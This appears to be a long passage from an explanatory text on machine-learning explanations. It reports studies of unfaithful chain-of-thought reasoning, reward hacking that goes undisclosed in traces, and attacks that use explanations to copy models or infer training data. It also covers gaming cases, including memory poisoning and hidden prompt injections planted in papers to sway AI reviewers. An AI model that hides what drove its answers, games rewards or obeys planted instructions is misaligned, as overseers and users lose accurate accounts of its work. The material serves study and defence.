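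An auditor who can inspect the weights has an easier option, which is to collect decisions from real customers, run their applications through the model herself and check whether the results match. This works for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, but only if the provider doesn't choose the customers.

Neither method shows that a model is fair. A provider can prove that it used the committed model for everyone and still supply a sample of test cases that makes the model look fair.

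## Written explanations from language models

A lender can also have a language model read each application, decide, and write out its reasons. These reasons are usually fluent but can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with them.

### Reasons as further output

SHAP's formula ties its attributions to the model's outputs, so the three attributions in the loan example had to add up to −130. A language model's written reasons have no similar constraint. The model generates them one token at a time, like the rest of its output, and no step checks them against the computation behind its decision. Once it has written "refused", "because of two missed payments" is a likely continuation whether or not the missed payments affected the decision. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the explanations these models give by default usually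 support the answer but don't necessarily reflect how the model reached it.

Many models now write at length before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a trace can influence the answer, which a reason written afterwards cannot do. But it may still leave out whatever settled the matter. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three kinds of unfaithful trace, each with its own test:

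- The prompt has already determined the answer, and the trace only justifies it. Researchers test for this by planting a hint and checking whether the trace mentions it.
- Writing the trace helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers alter the trace and see whether the answers get worse.
- The choice of words carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning and, again, see whether the answers get worse.

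*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for reasons may also change its decision. A model that has to explain itself during an audit could therefore decide differently than it would when answering a customer without an explanation.

### Planting a hint

The hint test is the most common of the three:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C.
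3. If the model switches to C, count the hint as having changed the answer.
4. Among those cases, count how many explanations acknowledge the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues established the method of giving models hints, such as an expert's suggested answer, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hints. They found that hints changed models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

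These figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether each trace presented its conclusion as depending on the hint. A second method accepted any trace that contained a telltale phrase and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

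The last column of the table, from the companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), shows how often words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer a user would read.

| Model | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel | In the reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
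| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

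The ranking depends heavily on the counting method. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by one method and first by the other. For the professor hint, the single judge found acknowledgement in 54% of cases and the second method in 97%, probably because traces often mention the professor and then argue as if his opinion made no difference. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 39% to 74.8% between the two studies, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model itself may have changed, so the rise doesn't show that it became more faithful. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

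The last column matters for anyone who sees only the final answer. Across all models, 55% of the hint-led cases mentioned the hint only in the reasoning, 32% mentioned it in both places, and 12% in neither. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 hint-led answers mentioned the hint. But the word search is crude because its keywords include common words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long trace than in a short answer.

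### Hints that arrive from elsewhere

Assistants that search a user's emails or notes can pick up hints about the user that are not in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 prompts that contained such hints, for example that the user held liberal or conservative views. Each hint was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and came either in the user's message or from a software tool. The researchers counted how often a model stated in its reasoning trace that it had decided to tailor the answer to the user.

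All 15 models stated this less often when the clue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. But a low rate does little harm if the model seldom follows the clue, so Gema and colleagues also calculated

$$\text{unstated tailoring} = \text{share that follow the clue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that state it}).$$

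If half the answers follow the clue and 40% of those come with a stated decision to do so, 30% of all answers follow it without saying so. This share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for the tool clues. Some of these answers would probably have matched the user's views anyway. The study used only cases where the model took no firm position without the clue, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

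Telling the models to name the source of everything they used didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between message and tool for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated tailoring to the user's message increased.

Gema and colleagues also asked two other models to spot tailored answers. Reading the trace as well as the answer raised their detection score by less than 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

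Figures for the leading closed models are harder to compare. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's scores show some unfaithful reasoning in its recent models, though the more powerful ones tend to show less. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reveals less about its behaviour than its predecessor's did.

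### When training rewards a good-looking explanation

If a grader sees only the text, training can improve the text without changing the behaviour it describes. Suppose a model can find a leaked answer key during training. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the grader deducts 0.5 if the explanation mentions the key. Without the key, the model gets 40% of the questions right, so it averages 0.4 points per question. It averages 0.5 if it uses the key and says so, and 1 if it uses the key without mentioning it.

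| Behaviour | Explanation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copies from the key | Mentions the key | 0.5 |
| Copies from the key | Presents a worked solution | 1.0 |
| Solves the problem | Presents a worked solution | 0.4 |

Training favours the behaviour in the second row. The penalty was meant to discourage copying, but it only stops the model from mentioning that it copied. Davies and Bearman warn that developers create this pressure when they penalise particular content in the reasoning. Rewarding explanations for sounding convincing would have the same effect if graders preferred a worked solution to a mention of the answer key.

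Grading only the answers avoids this pressure but doesn't reward faithfulness. Both rows that involve copying would then earn 1 point, so a model would earn nothing extra for mentioning the key. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward (the reward hacking described earlier), but their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Young suggests that answer-only rewards may also explain why so many models mention a hint in the reasoning and omit it from the answer, though neither of his studies tested this hypothesis.

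### What readers make of the explanations

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each type of explanation. One group read a summary of the reasoning because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of full traces.

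| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The table doesn't support this for traces, which left the acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Acceptance of wrong answers was about 4 points higher with one-sided arguments, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce a difference of 7 points. Chance could also easily explain the apparent benefit of seeing both sides. The evidence that acceptance of right answers rose is somewhat stronger, because that increase was larger.

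More troublingly, participants found the one-sided arguments most informative about how the AI had reached its answer. They said that 83% of these arguments helped them understand the process, compared with 56.5% of the traces. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments, and it had played no part in producing the answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1.

Palod and colleagues summarise earlier studies with similar findings. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while showing sources or inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones. The study measured stated trust, so it doesn't show how much unfaithful explanations worsen people's decisions.

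### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The hint test counts failures to mention a hint that changed the model's answer, so there are fewer cases to count as models stop falling for hints. The test may also set the wrong standard, since *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) proposes that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

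They gave a model a case, such as a patient's record, and collected its answer and explanation. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

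If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider can't work out from its answer.

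However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Such cases didn't dominate the results. In predictions of people's income, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did.

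### When the answer depends on the written steps

A trace is more likely to be informative if the model can't do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why, based on the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a calculation needs more successive steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

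The evidence broadly fits this account. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which reasoning traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to perform well. It also cites a 2026 study of "performative" reasoning, in which the model had already settled on an answer but kept generating steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* used 13 evaluations and found that longer traces revealed more about models' behaviour.

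This also helps explain the poor results on planted hints. A model that needs to write out a long calculation will show it, but a model can copy a professor's answer without writing any steps. Models also need written steps for fewer and fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra can do far more without them than earlier OpenAI models could.

### Training explanations to be faithful

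Training can improve faithfulness if the reward depends on what the model does as well as what it writes. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ran a model on each question with and without a hint. They rewarded a reasoning trace if a second model could use it to predict the first model's answer to the other version. When a trace failed this test, the first model rewrote it to state the hint's influence, and Hase and Potts used the successful rewrites as training examples. A trace that attributed an answer to the hint when the hint hadn't changed it would also fail, so the model couldn't score well by mentioning every hint.

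On a set of questions about logical entailment, training raised the share of hint-led answers that the second model could identify from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The trained model could still follow hints, but its traces showed when it did, as in one that read, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Training worked much better than asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt, and it usually changed accuracy on the questions by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

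The training helped less with other kinds of influence. It barely helped with hints that an answer was wrong rather than right. When Hase and Potts used varied changes to the question instead of hints, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and training on hints didn't carry over to these changes.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a feature attribution method to create one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful, then trained models on them. Faithfulness improved on three classification tasks and in three styles of explanation, and there were signs of improvement on unfamiliar tasks. The results depend on the attributions used for training, which can be unfaithful.

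A faithfulness score is also a proxy, and training can raise one score more than another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared "contextual" and "parametric" measures of faithfulness and found that gains didn't transfer equally in both directions between them. Researchers are also looking for evidence outside the text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from the model's internal activity as it writes each token. This check requires access to the model itself.

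## What explanations reveal to someone attacking the model

Honest explanations also carry a risk, because anyone who receives one learns something about how the model works. A competitor can use explanations to copy the model. Other attackers can use them to find out whose records the provider trained it on, or to find inputs that evade detection.

### Copying a linear model

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a linear formula on 20 features. A competitor who wants the formula must find 20 weights and the intercept. If the lender returns only scores, this takes 21 queries, because each query supplies one equation. The competitor can submit one invented applicant, then 20 more that each raise a different feature by one unit, and the change in score from the first applicant is that feature's weight.

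A single gradient explanation is also enough to recover a linear formula, because the formula's gradient is its list of weights. The attacker can then calculate the intercept from the score that comes with the explanation. In the three-feature loan formula, the gradient is (4, −40, −15) and our applicant scored 295, so the intercept is 295 − 120 + 80 + 45 = 300.

A competitor can recover a linear model's weights from SHAP attributions with two queries. Each feature's attribution equals weight × (value − average), and subtracting one applicant's attribution from another's cancels the unknown average. If an income of £30,000 gets an attribution of −40 and an income of £50,000 gets +40, the attribution rises by 80 over £20,000, so the weight is 4 per £1,000 of income.

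Counterfactuals help a competitor most when the lender reveals only approvals and refusals. A letter saying that £50,000 would have been enough gives the competitor a point exactly on the cut-off. Without the letter, a competitor who knew only that this point lay between £30,000 and £94,000 would need six test applications to find it to the nearest £1,000. A letter that only names missed payments as the reason reveals much less.

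### Copying a neural network

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends the gradient attack to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit switches on at a flat boundary in the input space, where the gradient jumps by that unit's weights. The attack moves along a random line, finds each jump by binary search and calculates the weights from it, then uses further predictions to determine their signs. For a network with $h$ hidden units, it needs on the order of $h \log h$ queries, regardless of the number of inputs. An attack that uses only predictions needs at least on the order of $h$ times the number of inputs. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

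For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the predictions and the gradients of the original.

| Model copied | Target | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | Same accuracy as the original | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 photos | Successful copy | 100 | 10,000 |
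| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photos | 75% accuracy | One tenth as many | Ten times as many |

Part of the saving comes from the size of the replies, since a gradient for a 784-pixel image contains 784 numbers for every number in the prediction. The saving was smaller for the larger networks, and gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 was trained to imitate a VGG11. Averaging gradients with SmoothGrad, which makes an explanation harder to manipulate, gave practically no protection against copying.

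*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) collects later results in a review of 25 attacks that use explanations. The MEGEX attack copied a CIFAR-10 classifier without any photos of its own, reaching 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries. A similar attack without explanations took 20 million. A 2020 attack by Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs used counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with about 93% of an income model's decisions after 1,000 queries. Decision trees are even more exposed, since a 2025 attack recovered some exactly from counterfactuals.

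Explanations help attackers copy some models much more than others. In one study, adding explanations to predictions raised a copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. Another attack, AUTOLYCUS, used LIME and SHAP explanations to choose its queries. It closely copied a breast-cancer model with 100 queries, but pixel-by-pixel explanations of images were too uninformative to help.

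### Finding out who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether the provider used it to train the model. If the provider trained the model only on diabetic patients' records, confirming that this record was among them reveals that the person has diabetes.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that gradient explanations can reveal whether a record was in the model's training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the records it learns from. Far from the boundary, small changes to a record hardly affect the prediction, so the gradient's entries are small and similar. The attacker computes the variance of these entries and guesses that the record was in the training data if the variance falls below a threshold. Half of the records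 used to test the attack were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The attack did better than guessing on shopping histories, which had 600 features, and Texas hospital stays, which had 6,170. It failed on census records and diabetic patient records, where the models did almost as well on new records as on their training data and so had memorised little. It also failed on CIFAR photos, because gradients vary so much between images.

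*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reran this kind of attack on other image networks, using seven explanation methods. The attack was right 59% to 62% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 71% to 78% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50% for guessing. But these averages don't show whether the attacker can be confident about any particular person. When the attacker could wrongly flag only one non-member in 1,000, the attack found at most 0.6% of members, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

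On that stricter measure, Ben Hmida and colleagues' attack found up to 43.5% of members with the same seven methods, and up to 80.8% across all 15 methods tested. They report up to 74.9% more leakage than an earlier attack, and Oksuz and colleagues repeat that figure, but it doesn't match the detailed results, where the new attack's rate ranges from a quarter of the earlier attack's to 25 times as high. The attack also had advantages that a real attacker may lack. It was trained on non-members from a different kind of data, so it may have partly recognised the source, and the paper reports the best of 20 runs. When members and non-members came from the same source, the attack found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10.

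Explanations may also add nothing to what the attacker can already see. Shokri and colleagues combined gradients with predictions and the model's error on each record, and the combination did no better than the error alone. However, an attacker needs the correct answer for a record to calculate that error.

Explanations that list influential training records are much riskier, because they show training records directly. Shokri and colleagues requested the five most influential records for each training patient in the diabetes data. For 63% of patients, the five included their own record. This was true of every child under 10, though each training set of 2,000 had only about four such children. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish pictures, repeated queries recovered 1,790.

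### Distance to a counterfactual

A counterfactual can also reveal whether a record was in the training set, because the distance between the two shows roughly how far the record is from the decision boundary. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) describes an attack that uses this distance and needs only one counterfactual per person. The attacker also trains "shadow models" on similar data to learn what distances to expect for people who weren't in the training set.

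The table shows how often the attack was right, with members and non-members counted equally. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Method of Wachter and colleagues | Random search | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 59.2% | 53.3% | 63.9% |
| Adult (income) | 51.3% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Diabetes | 51.5% | 51.4% | No counterfactuals found |

Only the home-equity results are clearly better than chance. The best of them required the attacker to reverse the rule, treating short distances as a sign of membership. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the generative model, which makes counterfactuals resemble real data, places them close to the records it learned from.

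With false alarms limited to 1% of non-members, that attack correctly flagged 5.1% of members. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would flag 51 members and 10 non-members, so about five in six of the people flagged would be members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, it would flag 51 members and 990 non-members for every 100,000 candidates, and 95% of the people flagged would be non-members.

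The risk may be greater when the data has more features. The attack worked better on synthetic data with thousands of features, while these real datasets had fewer than 50. Oksuz and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of brain recordings in which counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

### Choosing which features to change

Someone who wants malware to get past a detector has to change the program's features without breaking it. Attributions show which features contribute most to the verdict, so the attacker can try those first.

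Suppose a detector adds up 100 features with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can shift each feature by 0.05. An explanation that gives the gradient shows the sign of every weight, so the attacker can shift every feature in the direction that lowers the score, reducing it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. An attacker who guesses the signs will typically change the score by only about 0.05, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. But 101 ordinary queries would also reveal the signs, so the explanation mostly saves the attacker effort.

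A counterfactual saves an attacker even more work, because it is already an input that gets the other decision. The same information helps an honest applicant adapt to a disclosed rule. Neither kind of explanation guarantees a successful attack, since the features that matter most may be ones that malware needs in order to function.

*MISLEAD* (2024) uses SHAP to guide attacks on classifiers of tabular data, and *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) uses it to test malware detectors. In a case study, *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) found that analysing features in advance improved evasion.

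The size of the gain in evasion is much less certain than the savings in model copying. A high success rate doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the same attack might have worked without it. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2024 membership inference attack that used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter. A version that chose the parts without explanations also did much better than older attacks. A fair test of evasion would compare attackers with and without explanations, giving both the same method and query budget.

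In security work, the provider can often choose who receives the explanation. A malware analyst can see the reasons for a verdict without revealing them to the person who submitted the file. But some systems expose explanations meant for analysts to attackers, as Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security. A lender can't reserve explanations for its own analysts, because the applicant who needs the reasons may also be the attacker.

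### What withholding explanations would prevent

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish explanations that a service releases from explanations that an attacker computes. Withholding explanations stops only the first kind, because anyone who can send enough queries can run LIME and many versions of SHAP. An attacker can also estimate a gradient by changing one input at a time. For a 784-pixel image, this takes 785 predictions instead of one explanation.

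Withholding explanations therefore makes these attacks harder but not impossible. It protects the model more if the service also returns only decisions, without scores. It works best for lists of influential training records, because outsiders can't compute them without the training data.

It does not protect explanations already sent. Suppose someone intercepts our applicant's SHAP attributions and knows the loan formula and the average applicant. Her income attribution is −40, so her income is 40 + (−40/4) = 30, or £30,000. The same calculation reveals her two missed payments and three recent applications. Oksuz and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that this reconstruction is exact for linear models, and a 2022 attack that approximated private inputs from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. Providers need to store and share explanations as carefully as the applications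 themselves.

### Noise, coarser explanations and query limits

Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation so that no single record can affect the result much. Under $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the method producing the counterfactuals has this property, no membership attack on them can have a balanced accuracy above

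$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}}{2}.$$

The limit is 54.8% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 81.6% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.98% for $\varepsilon = 8$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ need more noise, which reduces the model's accuracy and can make its advice more demanding for applicants.

Ben Hmida and colleagues trained networks with a slightly weaker form of differential privacy and $\varepsilon$ between 8 and 10, which guarantees little privacy. They compared this with a defence that needs less computation and doesn't change the network. For explanation methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leaked less. For the others, they capped extreme attributions, removed weak ones and added noise. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 members that their attack found, with one false alarm allowed per 1,000 non-members.

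| Explanation method | No defence | Changed explanations | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | 5.24% | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.38% | 0.84% | 0.19% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ProtoDash (shows typical examples) | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
| Anchors (gives if-then rules) | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

Private training reduced the networks' performance by 2.5% to 10%, depending on the dataset, and barely helped with the last two methods. In ProtoDash's case, this is probably because it displays actual records, which private training does not hide.

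Changing the explanations looks better, and the paper reports an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. But it measures usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score. Although the attack found fewer members, the results don't show that the explanations remained faithful.

Noise used as a defense also has to be matched to the attack. In one copying study that Oksuz and colleagues review, perturbing the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. If the service adds fresh noise to every reply, an attacker can request the same explanation 100 times and average the replies to remove 90% of the noise. Differential privacy for training records doesn't prevent someone from copying the model or protect the data in an applicant's own report.

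Coarser explanations leak less because they contain less information. Ben Hmida and colleagues found that dividing an image into fewer, larger patches improved privacy for SHAP but made its explanations less useful. A lender that names one reason out of 20 reveals far less than one that sends 20 numbers, but the applicant doesn't learn how much she has to change. Giving her one counterfactual instead of several also makes the model harder to copy, but she may not be able to act on the one she gets.

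Query limits barely affect ordinary users, since few need more than a handful of explanations. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, MEGEX's 2.5 million queries would take almost seven years, but the counterfactual attack on the income model would take one day, and a single gradient would still reveal a linear model's formula. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. Limits do little against membership inference, because the attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues needs only one counterfactual for each person it targets.

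## Documented cases in deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which the researchers knew who was gaming what. Cases in deployed systems come to light through odd patterns in data, leaked documents or journalists' inquiries. Several of the best-documented cases involve simple formulas rather than machine learning.

### A poverty score in Colombia

Colombia's government gave subsidised health insurance and other benefits to households with low scores on a poverty index. Interviewers visited each household and recorded its circumstances, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. In cities, a household usually needed a score of 47 or lower to qualify.

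Camacho and Conover (2011) found two kinds of manipulation in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. At first, some local politicians timed the interviews around local elections. Later, after local officials received the scoring formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the eligibility cut-off. Their earlier draft (2010) describes this second kind as direct manipulation, in which somebody lowered some households' scores.

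Such a break is easy to see in the data because, without manipulation, the number of households should not jump between scores of 47 and 48. If about 10,000 households belong at each score and officials move 3,000 from 48 to 47, the counts become about 13,000 at 47 and 7,000 at 48, although nobody's circumstances have changed.

The timing alone wouldn't prove that releasing the formula caused the break, since other things may have changed in the same period. The position of the break is better evidence, because somebody had to know what score a given set of answers would produce to put so many households just inside the limit. The break was also larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials were trading benefits for votes.

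The phone owners in Kenya had to go to some trouble to change their own behaviour. Officials in Colombia could alter any answer on a form with almost no effort, so putting more weight on features that are hard for households to fake would not have stopped them. Withholding the formula would have made precise alterations harder, but politicians were already timing the interviews before officials had it. Colombia introduced a revised index in 2003.

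### Renting a stranger's credit history

In the United States, a credit card holder can add an "authorised user", who may spend on the account but isn't liable for the debt. The credit bureau Experian explains in *What Is Piggybacking Credit?* that the account's history appears on both people's credit reports, including payments made before the authorised user joined. Payment history makes up roughly 35% of a FICO score, the most widely used American credit score, and the age of a person's accounts makes up another 15%.

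Some companies charge a fee, often around $500 per account, to have a customer added as an authorised user on a stranger's old, well-managed credit account. The customer usually gets no card and can't spend anything, but her credit score rises because of the stranger's record of paying bills.

Scoring companies could stop this by ignoring authorised users, but the law limits them. An anti-discrimination rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to consider accounts that a person shares with a spouse. Card companies generally report all authorised users without indicating which ones are spouses, so a scoring model can't distinguish a spouse from a stranger who paid to be added (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010, *Credit Where None is Due?*).

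People with little credit history of their own benefit most, because one good account then makes up much of their file. The journal version of the same study, *Credit Where None Is Due?* (Canner, Brevoort and Avery, 2013), warns that renting an account may help people get credit they would not otherwise have qualified for.

A newer study reported by Money indicates the size of the effect, although it covers young people added by relatives, not paying customers. Their scores rose by 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been authorised users. The study found that these higher scores overstated their true credit quality. About 16% of 21-year-olds were authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010, so the free practice may distort scores more than the paid one. Many of the parents presumably just wanted their child to have a card, but the score rises whatever their motive.

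Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, said in 2007 that its next version would ignore authorised users. In 2008 it reversed that decision and said the new version would still count them but reduce the effect of rented accounts. Ignoring authorised users would also have discarded real information about married people who manage an account together.

### Search rankings and AI answers

Search engines rank pages partly by how many other sites link to them, on the assumption that people link to pages they find useful. Website owners have known this since the late 1990s, and some buy links.

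David Segal described a large example in *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (New York Times, February 2011). For months, the department store J. C. Penney had ranked first in Google's results for terms as general as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A search specialist consulted by the newspaper found 2,015 pages that linked phrases such as "evening dresses" to Penney's site, many of them on sites unrelated to clothes. Penney denied any part in placing the links and fired its search consultants. Google then manually lowered the store's rankings. Penney's average position for 59 search terms the newspaper tracked fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February.

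That case shows how much the links had raised Penney's search rankings, because Google removed their effect within days while the rest of the site stayed the same. It also shows the limits of automatic detection at the time. Google had caught Penney breaking its rules before, yet the new links kept working until a reporter asked about them.

People now try to influence the answers of chatbots that search the web. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that, as a test, he had published a page on his website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The test was easy because no other page dealt with the question. A single false article about the best mortgage or mattress would compete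 with thousands of other pages and would probably have much less effect.

Companies are also trying to plant preferences in the memory of AI assistants. In *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers examined "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Some of these buttons open the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures cover only attempts, and it is hard to measure from outside how often they changed a later recommendation because each user's assistant has its own memory.

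### Hidden instructions in papers and CVs

The null model that topped the chatbot leaderboards in 2024 worked by getting the grader to treat the text it was grading as grading instructions. Authors and job applicants have tried the same method on the AI tools that reviewers and employers use.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted before formal review) contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews or leave out any negatives. The papers came from authors at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white text or a tiny font. A human reader would see a blank margin, but a language model given the file's text receives the instruction too.

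Seventeen papers are very few among the many thousands that researchers post every month, but the true number is probably higher, since a search for known phrases misses other wordings. One co-author, at the Korean university KAIST, called the practice inappropriate and said he would withdraw the paper. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI, which many conferences forbid.

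In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), Janis Keuper found that simple instructions hidden in scientific papers could raise the share that language models recommended for acceptance to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended more than 95% of papers even without the hidden instructions, which left little room for an increase. The instructions would also not affect a reviewer who reads the paper and uses a model only to polish the wording.

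In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest, called hidden instructions scientific misconduct. Its organisers rejected the argument that the instructions affect only reviewers who break the rules. They compared hiding instructions to offering a reviewer money on the first page of a paper, which is wrong even though reviewers are not allowed to take bribes.

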